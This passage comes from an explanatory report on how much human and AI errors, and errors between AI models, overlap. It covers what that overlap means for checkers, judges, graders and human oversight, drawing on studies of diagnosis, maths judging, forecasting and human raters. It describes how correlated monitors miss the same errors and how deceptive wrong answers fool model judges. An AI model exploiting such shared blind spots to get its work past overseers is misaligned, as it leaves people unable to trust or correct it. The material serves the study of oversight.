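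These figures imply that the model with the fewest omissions and an individual physician both missed the correct diagnosis in about 24% of cases, compared with 17% if their errors were independent. That corresponds to an error correlation of about 0.3. At least one of the two had the correct diagnosis in about 76% of cases, ten points more than the model alone. Merged lists from five physicians missed it in 22% of cases, and adding the same model's list would have cut that to about 15%. These gains are upper limits, because a merged list limited to five entries has to drop some diagnoses.

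Merging also made it easier to pick the right diagnosis. Two reasoners can both be wrong and still disagree when a question has many possible answers, unlike a yes/no question, and SNOMED CT contains more than 83,000 disorders. When a physician and a model both ranked a wrong diagnosis first, it was seldom the same one, so points were spread across different wrong diagnoses but accumulated for the right one. Two models made the same mistake more often than a model and a physician did.

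The study's vignettes are tidier than real patients, and the platform's editors may have favoured instructive cases over routine or very rare ones. Zöller and colleagues therefore regard the measured gains as an upper bound on what a clinic could expect. The five models are also old. Adding a physician already produced the smallest gain for the best of them, and in the kidney trial described earlier, the newer GPT-5 had the correct diagnosis among its top three about twice as often as unaided physicians did. No physician interacted with a model. A computer assembled the groups afterwards from stored answers and a formula picked the diagnoses, whereas a physician reading a model's list may overlook the right entry. Comparing list coverage also favours the models somewhat, because they always gave five diagnoses.

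### How much a second checker helps

Suppose an AI proposes 1,000 hypotheses, of which 10 are true, and a checker judges both true and false hypotheses correctly 90% of the time. The checker passes 9 of the true hypotheses and 99 of the 990 false ones. Only about 8% of the hypotheses it passes are true, because the AI proposed so many more false ones.

If we add a second, equally good checker and keep only the hypotheses that both pass, the result depends on how their errors correlate. If the errors are independent, 8.1 true and 9.9 false hypotheses remain on average, so 45% of the survivors are true. If the errors have correlation ρ, both checkers pass a false hypothesis with probability 0.01 + 0.09ρ and a true one with probability 0.81 + 0.09ρ.

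| | True hypotheses left | False hypotheses left | Share true |
|---|---|---|---|
| One checker | 9.0 | 99.0 | 8% |
| Two checkers, correlation 0 | 8.1 | 9.9 | 45% |
| Two checkers, correlation 0.1 | 8.2 | 18.8 | 30% |
| Two checkers, correlation 0.5 | 8.6 | 54.5 | 14% |
| Two checkers, correlation 1 | 9.0 | 99.0 | 8% |

Even a correlation of 0.1 between the checkers' errors nearly doubles the number of false hypotheses that survive. At 0.5, most of the benefit of using more than one checker is gone, although each is still right 90% of the time.

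When true hypotheses are rare, accepting fewer false ones matters far more than rejecting fewer true ones. If a single checker accepted 1% of false hypotheses instead of 10%, the share of true hypotheses among those it passed would rise from 8% to 48%. If it instead rejected 1% of true hypotheses rather than 10%, the share would rise only to 9%. A better generator, one that produced 100 true hypotheses in the 1,000 instead of 10, would raise the share to 50%, because the original checker would pass 90 true and 90 false ones.

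*Prompt Dominance and Asymmetric Verifier Costs* (2026) tested how unreliable checking affects accuracy by adding errors to a perfect checker's verdicts. A small language model answered each school maths problem 32 times, and the checker chose which answer to submit. With perfect verdicts, the submitted answer was right 77% of the time, which is how often the 32 answers included a right one. Flipping 10% of the verdicts at random reduced this to 53%, and flipping 30% reduced it to 29%. Submitting the most common answer, without a checker, was right 45.5% of the time, so using a poor checker can be worse than using none.

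Those flips were random, but real checkers tend to make the same mistakes repeatedly. Iyengar found that a third of wrong answers to one set of maths problems fooled at least six of eight language models acting as judges. Adding judges and following the majority can then lower the share of accepted answers that are correct. Suppose each judge accepts correct answers 90% of the time, deceptive wrong answers 70% of the time and other wrong answers 5% of the time, and that 30% of wrong answers are deceptive. A single judge accepts 24.5% of all wrong answers. A majority vote among many judges accepts every correct answer but also every deceptive one, so it accepts 30% of wrong answers. Compared with a single judge, the vote accepts 22% more wrong answers but only 11% more correct ones, so a smaller share of the accepted answers is correct. Iyengar proves that extra votes lower this share exactly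 when they increase acceptances of wrong answers by a larger percentage than acceptances of correct ones. Real judges met this condition on the maths problems but not on GPQA, a set of hard science questions.

### When a model checks its own proposals

A model that checks its own proposal uses the same information and ways of reasoning that produced it. If it proposed a drug because it had wrongly learned that the drug blocks a certain enzyme, the same error will make the proposal look sound on review. A similar model may well have learned the same error.

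In *When Does Verification Pay Off?*, Lu, Teehan and colleagues (2025) tested 37 models on nine sets of problems, ranging from Sudoku to social science. They measured the gain from a checker as the share of accepted answers that are right, minus the share of all answers that are right. In the worked example, one checker's gain would be about seven percentage points, from 1% to 8%. The gain was smallest when models checked their own answers, larger when the checker was another model from the same family, and largest when it was from a different family. Checkers accepted more of another model's wrong answers when that model's solutions were more similar to their own.

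Models that were better at solving problems were not better at improving their own answers. Lu and colleagues suggest that strong models already check their work while solving a problem, which leaves fewer errors for a separate check to find. Phrases such as "let me check" appeared in 96% of answers from the recent Qwen3 family, but in 1–2% of those from two older model families.

A model's second attempt at a problem may not be independent of its first, even when the first answer is hidden. Jin, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Verification Mirage*, tested this with six small models that answer questions about medical images. When the models solved the problems again without seeing their first answers, they repeated the same error, or one compatible with it, in 79% of cases. As checkers, the models accepted 71% of wrong answers. The odds of accepting a wrong answer were 2.3 to 8.5 times higher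 when it was the model's own, even after allowing for lenient checkers and for errors that fool everyone. Rounds of self-correction fixed at most 6% of the initially wrong answers in any of the five datasets.

A narrower check worked better. Jin and colleagues had a model identify the smallest visible difference between its answer and a rival answer, then look for that feature in the image without being told which answer the feature supported. This caught 24% of the wrong answers that the model had accepted, but also overturned 12% of the right ones. A person could do the same by asking what the scan would look like if the diagnosis were wrong, then checking for those signs.

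These were small models, but larger ones can have the same problem. *Hard2Verify* (2025), which tested leading models of its time on difficult mathematics, found that Gemini 2.5 Pro was worst at catching errors in its own solutions. But *Learning to Self-Verify Makes Language Models Better Reasoners* (2026) reports that even small models became much more accurate at checking their own solutions when trained to do so.

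When a different model checks the work, the benefit of its being different is hard to separate from the benefit of its being better. Song (2026), in *When Does a Second Model Help?*, planted 150 errors in 30 programs and documents written by a language model. Two reviews by that model found 42.7% of the errors, while one review by that model and one by a different model found 56.7%. But the mixed pair was not significantly better than two reviews by the strongest of the other models, so the different model may simply have been a better reviewer. The experiment is also weak evidence because the raw outputs of the same-model reviews no longer exist.

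### Software tests

A check is more independent if its result depends on something other than the opinion of a person or model. When a computer runs a program, the result depends on what the code does, however convincing the code looks. The check is less independent if the model writes both the code and the tests, because it can misread the task in the same way in both.

Tests can still be wrong. SWE-bench Verified is a set of 500 programming tasks from real open-source projects. Epoch AI's *SWE-bench Verified* explains that a model receives the code and a description of a problem, then changes the code, and automatic tests determine whether it passes. People screened these tasks by hand, partly because the tests in the original collection could reject correct solutions, as OpenAI's *Introducing SWE-bench Verified* explains.

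The screening missed some faulty tasks. OpenAI's *Why we no longer evaluate SWE-bench Verified* reports an audit of the 27.6% of tasks that models often failed. At least 59.4% of those, or about 82 of the benchmark's 500 tasks, had tests that rejected working code. The best score at the time was 80.9%, so faulty tests could account for many of the remaining failures. The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken* reports that OpenAI then endorsed another benchmark, SWE-Bench Pro, but withdrew its endorsement after finding that about 30% of those tasks were flawed too.

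A mistaken test can fail correct code, and wrong code can pass because a finite set of tests cannot cover every situation. Running the same tests again exposes neither fault, so someone has to read the solution, whether it passed or failed, and compare it with what the task was meant to achieve. This matters more as models improve, because a larger share of apparent failures will be mistakes in the tests.

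### Laboratory experiments

Because experiments are slow and expensive, it can be worth having an AI filter hypotheses first. If an experiment detects 80% of true hypotheses and wrongly confirms 5% of false ones, testing all 1,000 hypotheses from the earlier example would confirm 8 true and about 50 false. Testing only the 108 that the AI checker passed would confirm about 7 true and 5 false, if the experiment's errors are independent of the checker's. Filtering loses about one true hypothesis but avoids nearly 900 experiments, and it raises the share of confirmed hypotheses that are true from 14% to 59%.

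In *Scientific hypothesis generation by large language models*, GPT-4 proposed pairs of approved non-cancer drugs that might work together against a line of breast cancer cells while sparing a line of non-cancerous breast cells. The researchers tested 12 pairs in the laboratory, and 3 scored higher than the positive controls, which were combinations included for comparison. The researchers then gave GPT-4 the results, and it proposed more pairs. Of the 4 they tested, 3 had positive synergy scores. The success rates of the two rounds can't be compared directly, because a positive score is a different standard from beating the controls.

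Google's Co-Scientist, a set of AI agents that propose and rank hypotheses, also produced ideas that held up in testing. *AI co-scientist, an agent that generates research hypotheses, aiding drug discovery* reports that experts reviewed the system's 30 top-ranked proposals for existing drugs that might treat acute myeloid leukaemia and chose 5 for testing. Three of those killed leukaemia cells. For liver fibrosis, experts chose 3 of 15 proposals, and 2 worked.

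Five of the eight drugs tested had the desired effect, but that success rate reflects the work of the AI and the experts together. Nobody knows how many of the 37 rejected proposals would have worked, so we cannot tell how much of the success came from the proposals and how much from the selection. Testing a few rejected proposals at random would help to settle this. The experiments used cells and tissue in a laboratory, and a drug that kills leukaemia cells in a dish may still fail in patients. Clinical Laboratory International (2026) describes the results as preliminary.

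People are not always good at picking the best ideas before testing them. In *The Ideation–Execution Gap* (2025), 43 expert researchers each carried out a randomly assigned research idea, written by either an expert or a language model. Reviewers had rated the ideas beforehand, and reviewers also rated the finished projects. Between the two ratings, scores for novelty, excitement, effectiveness and overall quality fell more for the AI's ideas than for the human ones.

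*Modeling Authentic Research Trajectories* (2026) reports that the AI's ideas at first scored higher for effectiveness than the human ideas, at 6.00 against 4.83. Once researchers had carried the ideas out, the AI's score fell to 4.13, while the human score stayed almost level at 4.78. The final difference could be due to chance, but the AI's initial lead had gone. A model that writes persuasively can produce hypotheses that look better than they are, and a reviewer who sees only the proposal is likely to make the same mistake as the model.

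### Proof checkers

Lean, a program that checks every step of a mathematical proof written in its formal language, almost never accepts a wrong proof. An AI can therefore propose thousands of wrong proofs with little risk that one passes. Lean may reject a sound argument because a step is missing, but the author can fill the gap and try again.

In November 2026, the startup Physical Superintelligence (PSI) announced that it had used this method to prove the Aaronson–Ambainis conjecture in quantum computing. According to PSI's *A proof of the Aaronson-Ambainis conjecture* (2026), its research system, which ran an unreleased Anthropic model, had a complete proof on the third day, and Lean accepted it. The system later strengthened the result twice, and Lean also accepted the final version.

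The theorem is about polynomials in many variables whose values lie between 0 and 1 whenever each variable is 0 or 1. A variable's influence is how much flipping it changes the polynomial's value on average. If the polynomial has degree d and variance v, some variable has influence at least a fixed power of v/d, however many variables there are. It follows that a quantum computer cannot answer a yes/no question about random data with exponentially fewer queries to the data than an ordinary computer needs.

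In *Aaronson-Ambainis Conjecture proved! (By AI, of course)*, Aaronson (2026) wrote that he did not yet understand the proof but believed it because Lean had certified it and because human experts had gone through it and understood it. The experts included four researchers who had proved a special case in August and who wrote their own exposition of the full proof.

An earlier attempt shows why certification matters. Aaronson reports in *The Aaronson-Ambainis Conjecture (2008-2019)* that two mathematicians announced a proof of the same conjecture in 2019, then retracted it after a third found what looked like a fatal flaw in one of its lemmas. A human reader had to notice that flaw, whereas Lean would not have accepted the proof until someone repaired the step.

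But Lean verifies only the statement it is given, so a person still has to confirm that the formal statement is the intended one. Here, the words "however many variables there are" are essential. If the formal version let the bound shrink as the number of variables grew, the theorem would be easy, because some variable always has an influence of at least v divided by the number of variables. Lean would accept a proof of that weaker statement too. A small mistake in a definition, or a set of assumptions that nothing can satisfy, could cause the same problem. A physicist examined the Lean version of the PSI proof, according to the Ukrainian news site InternetUA (*ШІ за три дні довів математичну гіпотезу*, 2026).

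Checking a theorem's statement is usually much less work than reading its proof. Aaronson (2026), in *The stochastic parrots have apparently proved the Riemann Hypothesis*, notes that the AI-generated proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis runs to 17.4 million lines of Lean code. Nobody has to read all of those lines to trust the result, but someone has to read the theorem and the definitions it uses. Human review and Lean complement each other because Lean catches the gaps that people easily miss in a long argument, while people can check whether the definitions capture what mathematicians mean, which Lean cannot check.

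People may still not understand a proof after a computer has certified it. In October 2026, OpenAI released a Lean-certified proof of the Unique Games Conjecture, a central problem about how hard it is to find approximate solutions. Aaronson (2026) wrote in *The Mathocalypse* the next day that apparently no human had yet understood the proof. The complexity theorist Dana Moshkovitz, who had worked towards a proof for years, found the paper impossible to read without an AI's help. Mathematicians could already rely on the theorem, but they still had to learn which ideas in the proof might help solve other problems.

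People also have to work out what a proved statement implies. After PSI's announcement, someone declared in a widely followed post on X that the dream of quantum supremacy, in which quantum computers far outperform ordinary ones, was dead. Aaronson replied that the theorem rules out only one kind of speed-up, which he and Ambainis had already conjectured does not exist. The theorem does not affect the quantum algorithm for factoring large numbers or the use of quantum computers to simulate physics and chemistry.

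## How much do human and AI errors overlap in practice?

Researchers measure how much human and AI errors overlap by having people and models answer the same questions separately, then checking both sets of answers against an answer key. The largest direct comparison is by Shi and colleagues, who collected 35,613 judgements from 416 online raters on 3,957 items. The items came from eight datasets and resemble the work of overseeing an AI: judging whether a factual claim is true, a model's message is deceptive, or a planned action is unsafe. Raters worked either alone or with one of two kinds of AI help.

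Three raters answered each item alone, and their most common answer counted as the committee's. In the earlier comparison, these committees scored 62.5% and the language model Sonnet scored 65.3%. Someone who always chose correctly between the committee's answer and Sonnet's would have scored 78.0%, the oracle ceiling, because both were wrong on 22.0% of items. If their errors had been independent, both would have been wrong on only 13% of items, and the ceiling would have been 87%, nine points higher.

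Pairing Sonnet with people still had more potential than pairing it with a second model. On the 3,163 test items, the error correlation was 0.41 between the committees and a model, and 0.60 between Sonnet and Gemini, the study's other model. The oracle ceiling was 78.1% for the committees and Gemini, 79.1% for the committees and Sonnet, and 74.9% for the two models. The committees were slightly less accurate than either model, yet they corrected more of Sonnet's errors than Gemini did on seven of the eight datasets. Steyvers and colleagues found a similar contrast for distorted photographs. Physicians and models also tend to miss different diagnoses.

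Some of these disagreements reflect a difference in caution more than a difference in knowledge. In one group of tasks for a household robot, people correctly refused 48 unsafe tasks that Sonnet accepted, while Sonnet correctly refused two that people accepted. Sonnet also correctly accepted 15 safe tasks that people refused, while people correctly accepted one that Sonnet refused. A developer might capture part of the human contribution here by making Sonnet more cautious. However, Sonnet was more suspicious than people of reports about share trading. It labelled as deceptive 31 honest reports that people judged correctly, while people made the opposite mistake on two.

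The figures apply to tasks on which models often make mistakes. Shi and colleagues looked for datasets on which a test model scored below 70% and rejected several on which models were nearly perfect. If a model is right on 96% of items, a person can correct at most the other 4%, however little their errors overlap.

### What happened when people saw the model's work

Shi and colleagues tried two ways of using AI to help raters. In the first, Sonnet suggested up to three answers with a short reason for each. Raters saw these in random order, without Sonnet's confidence in them, and chose one. In the second, Gemini divided the question into subtasks, filled in the answers it was confident about and left the rest to the rater.

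Overall, human accuracy hardly changed. It was 62.5% without help, 61.7% with the suggested answers and 64.5% with the subtasks. But on items that Sonnet got wrong when working alone, the committees' accuracy fell from 36.7% to 20.6% with Sonnet's suggestions. On items that Gemini got wrong, it fell from 36.2% to 21.8% with Gemini's subtasks. On items that the models got right, it rose by 7.3 points with Sonnet's suggestions and 11.5 points with Gemini's subtasks.

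These accuracies also determine how often the committee and the model were wrong together, and hence the error correlation:

| | Only the humans right | Only the model right | Both wrong | Error correlation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sonnet and unassisted people | 12.7% | 15.5% | 22.0% | 0.39 |
| Sonnet and people who saw its suggestions | 7.1% | 10.7% | 27.6% | 0.62 |
| Gemini and unassisted people | 13.2% | 14.2% | 23.4% | 0.41 |
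| Gemini and people who saw its subtasks | 8.0% | 6.9% | 28.6% | 0.68 |

When people had help, their errors became about as similar to the model's as another model's errors were. The oracle ceiling for Sonnet and the committees fell from 78.0% to 72.4% because assisted people corrected fewer of Sonnet's mistakes.

Offering alternatives did little to prevent this. When Sonnet's preferred answer was wrong but another of its suggestions was right, raters who picked from the list chose the right one only 11% of the time on one dataset and 16% on another. In one case, a trading agent told its manager about an insider tip, and the answer key classed the message as honest. All three unassisted raters also called it honest. All three raters who saw Sonnet's suggestions called it deceptive, though they were less confident on average than the unassisted raters.

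The subtasks often left people little to do. On one dataset, Gemini filled in 96% of them, and 86.5% of sessions had no blanks. Subtasks could also mislead people even when Gemini's own final answer was correct. On a question asking for a Danish film director, the three raters saw Gemini's answers to the intermediate steps but not its correct final answer. Each rater started from a different intermediate answer and arrived at a different wrong director.

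These comparisons are observational. Shi and colleagues collected the data for each condition in a separate study, and their records do not establish that they assigned raters at random. However, raters who saw the model's suggestions were less accurate where the model was wrong and more accurate where it was right. Following the model would explain both differences, while a weaker group of raters would not readily explain the combination. The quality of the advice also matters. On two factual datasets, the models could search the web when they worked alone but not when they helped people. On one of these, people were 26.3 percentage points less accurate with Sonnet's suggestions than without help.

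Small differences in data handling could also have changed the result. At one stage, the unassisted committees on a factual dataset had an average of 7.26 answers per question, and the assisted ones had about 3.15. This made unassisted people look better, because larger committees vote more accurately. On another dataset, software discarded 25.8% of the unassisted answers because of their formatting, but only 0.08% of those given with subtasks. Shi and colleagues found and corrected both problems.

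### How much of the opportunity routing recovered

Shi and colleagues tested routing between the human and AI answers in 260 configurations, each a combination of dataset, confidence measure, calibration method and human–model pairing. For each, they used the routing rule that did best on the test items, which makes routing look better than it is. Even so, routing scored on average 0.3 points below the human or the AI alone, whichever was better.

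Some small gains are not visible in that average. Over all the test items together, the best rule for combining Sonnet with unassisted committees was right 68.0% of the time, compared with 67.0% for Sonnet alone. The ceiling was 79.1%, so the rule gained about one percentage point of a possible twelve.

The main difficulty is that confidence is a weak guide to who is right. If we pick one of Sonnet's right answers and one of its wrong answers at random, its stated confidence is higher for the right one 73% of the time. The figure is 68% for Gemini and 64% for the human committees, with their level of agreement used as the measure of confidence. Guessing would give 50%. Rescaling the confidence scores improved their calibration but did not necessarily make them better at separating right answers from wrong ones.

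Confidence is least useful when a model makes the same mistake every time. One measure of confidence was how often Sonnet repeated an answer over five attempts. On unsafe household tasks, Sonnet gave the same wrong answer all five times in 39 cases that the committee got right. The rule for choosing between their answers broke ties in Sonnet's favour, so it chose the wrong answer in all 39 cases. Another rule chose Gemini's answer on every test item, so it missed all 418 items that only the committee got right.

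A router can instead use the content of the question. Shi and colleagues gave a language model a list of the kinds of question on which people had outperformed AI in an earlier study, and asked it to decide who should answer each new one. On average, this routing scored about one point lower than the AI alone, a difference that could be due to chance. The patterns from the earlier study apparently did not hold for these tasks.

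### Forecasts of uncertain events

Byun and Wilder measured much higher overlap in forecasting. They compared GPT-5 with expert forecasters on 181 ForecastBench questions about future events and found an error correlation of 0.96. When they used the smaller GPT-5-mini to predict the results of 43 social-science survey experiments, the correlation was only 0.22.

Error here means the signed gap between the forecast and the outcome, which makes the ForecastBench figure hard to interpret. Suppose two people each give a 50% chance that a fair coin will land heads. If it does, both forecasts are 50 points too low, and if it doesn't, both are 50 points too high. Their errors are perfectly correlated, although neither person has made a mistake.

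The same thing happens, less completely, when forecasts differ. Let p be the best possible estimate of an event's probability before it happens, and suppose that two forecasters miss p by independent amounts of typical size s. The outcome differs from p by an amount that both forecasters share, and its variance is p(1 − p). The correlation between their errors is therefore:

error correlation = p(1 − p) / (p(1 − p) + s²)

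If p is 50% and each forecaster typically misses it by 10 percentage points, this is 0.25 / 0.26, or 0.96. Two forecasters can thus produce the figure that Byun and Wilder report without sharing any avoidable mistake. Averaging their forecasts would still help, because it would halve the variance of their independent misses. But those misses are a small part of their total error. The rest comes from the randomness of the outcome, which a second forecaster can't reduce.

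The ForecastBench data may also contain a fault, such as outcomes coded the wrong way round, which would make the errors of people and models look more alike. The human forecasts had an average squared error of 0.514, whereas answering 50% to every question would score 0.25, and expert forecasters are unlikely to do so much worse than a constant guess. A simple statistical adjustment of the human forecasts reduced their error to 0.154. Because of both this possible fault and the unpredictability of the outcomes, the 0.96 figure is weak evidence about how often people and models share avoidable mistakes.

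The survey experiments are more informative because forecasters predicted the size of an effect rather than a single uncertain event. Their errors still share some noise, because they are all compared with the same imperfect measurement of each effect.

Byun and Wilder also tried to make the models' errors less like people's by changing the prompt. In some prompts, they told the model to predict the human error and correct for it, and in others to reason differently from its first attempt or to ignore background information. In a contrarian prompt, they told it to give an unreasonable forecast in the opposite direction from typical forecasters. Only one of the 12 combinations of prompt and dataset produced a negative correlation. The contrarian prompt lowered the correlation from 0.22 to −0.34 on the survey experiments, but only to 0.50 on ForecastBench, where one of the prompts about human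 error raised it to 0.995.

Even the one success was modest. In the survey experiments, adding the model's ordinary predictions to the adjusted human ones reduced the squared error by about 3%. Adding its contrarian predictions reduced it by about 6%, even though they were less accurate on their own than the ordinary ones.

The relationship between human and AI forecasts also varied by topic. When Byun and Wilder applied a formula fitted to the other topics to experiments on attitudes to immigration, its squared error was about six times that of a formula fitted to immigration experiments. Someone who has learned to combine their own judgement with a model's on one topic may therefore have to relearn how to do so for another.

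### How similar language models' errors are

A second model could replace the human partner if it made different mistakes from the first. In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) measured how often models gave the same wrong answer, using two public collections of answers to multiple-choice questions. In the Helm collection of 71 models, when two models were both wrong, they gave the same answer 60% of the time on average, compared with 33% if they had chosen randomly among the wrong options. In a HuggingFace collection of 349 models, the figures were 42% and 13%.

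This measure covers only questions that both models got wrong, so it does not show how common such questions are. The comparison with random choice also overstates the similarity, because some wrong options are more tempting than others. If three wrong options attract 70%, 20% and 10% of mistaken answers, two independent models will match on 54% of their joint errors.

That objection doesn't explain why some pairs of models are more alike than others. Kim and colleagues found more matching errors between models from the same company, models with the same underlying architecture and models that were more accurate. Buying models from two different companies doesn't guarantee independent opinions either. One model from Google and one from the company Writer gave the same wrong answer to 99.87% of the questions both missed, although neither company had publicly described a connection.

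Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, also found that more capable models make more similar mistakes. They had to correct for accuracy, because two models that are each right on 90% of questions will both be right or both be wrong on 82% of them even if their errors are independent. An existing measure called error consistency makes this correction:

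error consistency = (observed agreement − expected agreement) / (1 − expected agreement)

Agreement here means that both are right or both are wrong. Shi and colleagues' committees and Sonnet agreed on 71.8% of items, compared with the 53.8% expected if their errors were independent. Their error consistency is therefore 0.39, the same as their error correlation. Goel and colleagues extended error consistency to count different wrong answers as disagreement and to use the probability a model gives to each option. They compared 130 models with others of similar accuracy from different developers and found that similarity rose with accuracy.

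Models accept more wrong answers from models like themselves, which also distorts the grades they give. Kim and colleagues found that models used as graders overestimated the accuracy of models weaker than themselves, especially those from the same company. In an example from Goel and colleagues, a large Qwen model judged a small Qwen model to be right 71% of the time and a Llama model 67%, but the Llama model scored higher on multiple-choice versions of the questions, with 51% against the small Qwen model's 41%.

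Adding graders helps less than it would if their errors were independent. In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, Kohli (2026) had nine models from seven families judge how pairs of sentences relate, for example whether one contradicts the other. In the main dataset, their errors had an average correlation of 0.39, which makes the nine equivalent to 2.2 independent judges under the formula for dependent experts given earlier. A majority vote was right 72.0% of the time, compared with 71.8% for the best single model and about 94% for a simulated panel with independent errors. When all nine agreed, they were wrong about 9% of the time.

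*SynthAVE* (2026) used a panel of models to check labels for online shopping data. It reports a correlation of 0.53 between judges from the same model family and 0.34 between judges from different families. Its 21 judges were equivalent to about 2.6 independent ones. The panel still outperformed each individual judge, so a correlated panel can be useful. Adding a new model family helped more than adding another prompt for the same family.

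The average correlation across all pairs of judges was 0.39 in Kohli's main dataset and 0.36 in *SynthAVE*, slightly below the 0.41 that Shi and colleagues found between people and models. These figures do not show that a second model is as independent a partner as a person, because the studies used different questions and the correlation depends heavily on the questions. Shi and colleagues' comparison of 0.41 with 0.60 is more reliable because the people and both models answered the same items.

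### Why errors overlap, and how the causes distort the measurements

*Case difficulty.* Errors can be correlated because some cases are hard for everyone. Suppose two reasoners are each right on 95% of easy cases and 55% of hard ones, and their errors are independent within each group. If half the cases are easy and half are hard, their errors have a correlation of 0.21 over the whole set, despite having zero correlation within each group. Anyone who faces that mix of cases faces this overlap, but the same two reasoners would have a different correlation on a different mix.

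Kohli tested how much of the overlap in models' errors arises because some items are harder than others. Each item had been labelled by 100 people, and Kohli used how much they disagreed to group items of similar difficulty. Shuffling each model's errors within a group kept the effect of difficulty but removed any other link between the models. The average correlation fell from 0.39 to 0.06, so difficulty measured by human disagreement explains little of the overlap, though an item can be hard for language models without being hard for people. Goel and colleagues likewise found that mistakes were only slightly more similar on harder questions.

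Relying on the same evidence also leads people and models to make the same errors. Experiments usually give both the same written case, so they can overstate how much errors overlap in a clinic, where the physician also examines the patient. They can understate the overlap when the physician reads a summary that the model wrote.

Missing evidence may have led two models to the same error on one item in Shi and colleagues' data. Raters and models had to say which of two replies a user had preferred. The user had chosen a reply that ended with a question about a film, and both Sonnet and Gemini chose the other. Sonnet's stated reason was that the film seemed out of place without earlier context. The dataset left out the earlier conversation, which the user had seen and which may have explained the reference, so giving it to the models could remove the error.

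Language models learn from text that people wrote, so they may pick up common misconceptions, and a person who holds the same misconception will not notice the error. This is plausible, but none of these studies isolates this effect. Goel and colleagues mention earlier work in which image classifiers trained on more data made mistakes more like people's, but more data can also change a model in other ways. A direct test would train similar models with and without a particular misconception in the text and compare their errors with people's.

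Training can also make the overlap look smaller than it is. If the test questions and their answers were in the training text, the model may reproduce answers that it could not have worked out. It will then seem to avoid errors that people make, even though it would make the same kinds of errors on new questions.

If the answer key is wrong and two reasoners both give the true answer, the study records a shared error. The following table shows the error correlation this produces on yes/no questions when the reasoners' real errors are independent.

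| Share of keys that are wrong | Both reasoners really right 80% of the time | Both reasoners really right 95% of the time |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0 | 0 |
| 5% | 0.10 | 0.45 |
| 10% | 0.17 | 0.61 |

Shi and colleagues allowed up to 10% of a dataset's labels to be wrong, so faulty answer keys may have raised their figures somewhat. At the accuracies they measured, this could explain only part of a correlation of 0.4. The distortion is much larger for accurate reasoners, because they make few real errors and most of their apparent errors come from faulty keys. This may partly explain why better models seem to make more similar mistakes. On a question with a faulty key, they would all choose the true answer, and the measures used by Kim and colleagues and by Goel and colleagues would both count it as the same wrong answer.

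An answer key can also hide shared errors. Kohli took the majority view of the 100 people as correct, so a mistake that most people made would count as the right answer. With this key, Kohli estimated that a panel of people was equivalent to 4.0 to 5.8 independent votes, depending on the dataset, compared with 2.2 to 2.5 for the models. Part of this difference could come from using people's own majority as the key, though people may well be more independent of one another than models are.

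## How much weight should a person give to the AI's answer?

A person who sees an AI's answer has to decide how much weight to give it, and giving it too much or too little can do harm. Lee and See give examples of both in *Trust in automation* (2004), a review of research on how people rely on machines. On the cruise ship Royal Majesty, the crew did not step in when the automated navigation system malfunctioned, and the ship drifted off course for 24 hours before running aground. In some paper mills, operators rejected automated controllers that could have helped them.

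Lee and See call trust calibrated when it matches what the machine can do. They call trust above that level overtrust and trust below it distrust. Trust should also have good resolution, meaning it changes as much as the machine's capability does, and be specific to particular functions and moments. For example, a physician might trust a model's list of diagnoses more than its drug doses, and trust both less when the patient's records are incomplete.

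These definitions compare trust only with the machine, but the weight its answer deserves also depends on what the person already knows. *A Bayesian Framework for Human-AI Collaboration* gives the example of a disease that affects one person in 1,000. A physician and an AI each detect 70% of the sick and wrongly flag 1% of the healthy. If only one of them has examined a patient and flags the disease, the patient has a 6.5% chance of having it. If both flag it and their errors are independent, the chance is 83%.

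Now suppose the AI uses the same scan in the same way as the physician, so it flags exactly the same patients. Its flag then adds no information, and the probability stays at 6.5%. Even a correlation of 0.1 between their flags, within the sick group and within the healthy group, would reduce the probability from 83% to 32%. The AI is equally accurate in all three situations, so its accuracy alone cannot determine how much weight it should get. Trust is calibrated, in an exact sense, if the person revises their estimate as much as they would if they knew how accurate both parties are and how much evidence the two share.

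### Three things to get right

A person can give the AI's answer the right weight only if the AI's stated confidence is accurate and the person knows both how good the AI is and how much its evidence overlaps with their own. Any one of these three conditions can fail while the others hold.

An AI's stated confidence is often wrong. *ConfidenceBench* (ffrench-Constant, Huang et al., 2026) asked 15 leading language models how confident they were in their answers. The most accurate model was not the best calibrated, and several models with reasonable accuracy scored worse than a calibrated random guesser. *Position* (2026), a paper on making language models more self-consistent, notes that models are often overconfident and that reinforcement learning, which rewards good outputs during training, can worsen their calibration.

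An AI's confidence estimates can help rank its answers even if the percentages are unreliable. In *Does a Frontier Large Language Model Know What It Can Solve?*, Khaitan, Ortega and colleagues (2026) had ChatGPT 5.6 Sol Ultra select open geometry conjectures that it gave at least a 50% chance of being within its reach. The model estimated its chance of settling each one and then attempted 87 of them. Across all pairs of one success and one failure, the success had the higher estimate about 71% of the time. Someone could use that ranking to choose which conjectures to try first.

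A person can also misjudge an AI that reports its confidence accurately. Someone who has watched a model solve hard mathematics might expect it to know a hospital's local prescribing rules equally well, and ignore the low confidence it reports.

Better-calibrated confidence does not show people how much evidence they share with the AI. *Human-AI Teaming Through the Lens of Calibration* (Nalisnick, Qian and colleagues, 2026) describes two earlier studies in which better calibration did not improve people's decisions. In one, people tended to do better when the displayed confidence was skewed. In the other, seeing confidence scores helped, but calibrating them made no difference.

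An AI's confidence can be right on average but wrong given what the person using it already knows. Suppose a model gives a patient an 80% chance of pneumonia, and 80% of all patients with that score have it. The physician has listened to this patient's chest and heard nothing unusual. Among patients with the same score and a clear chest, perhaps only half have pneumonia. For the physician to use the model's figure without adjusting it, the figure would have to be right at each level of the physician's own confidence, as well as overall.

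Like a person, software that merges human and AI answers can wrongly treat them as independent evidence. Nalisnick and colleagues examined a method that combines a model's probabilities with a record of which categories a human tends to confuse. The method assumes that, once we know the right answer, the human's response and the model's probabilities are unrelated. They proved that this assumption fails as the model approaches the best possible predictor, and that the combined probabilities then become increasingly miscalibrated.

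### What it costs to count the same evidence twice

*A Bayesian Framework* calculates how much harm correlation neglect does when a person and an AI both estimate a quantity, such as next month's demand for a product. An estimate's precision is one divided by the variance of its error, so more accurate estimates have higher precision. Let τ₀ be the precision of what anyone would know beforehand, τ_H the precision of the human's own evidence and τ_A that of the AI's.

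The human and the AI each average cues, small pieces of evidence from a common pool. The information overlap, λ, is the share of the AI's cues that the human already has.

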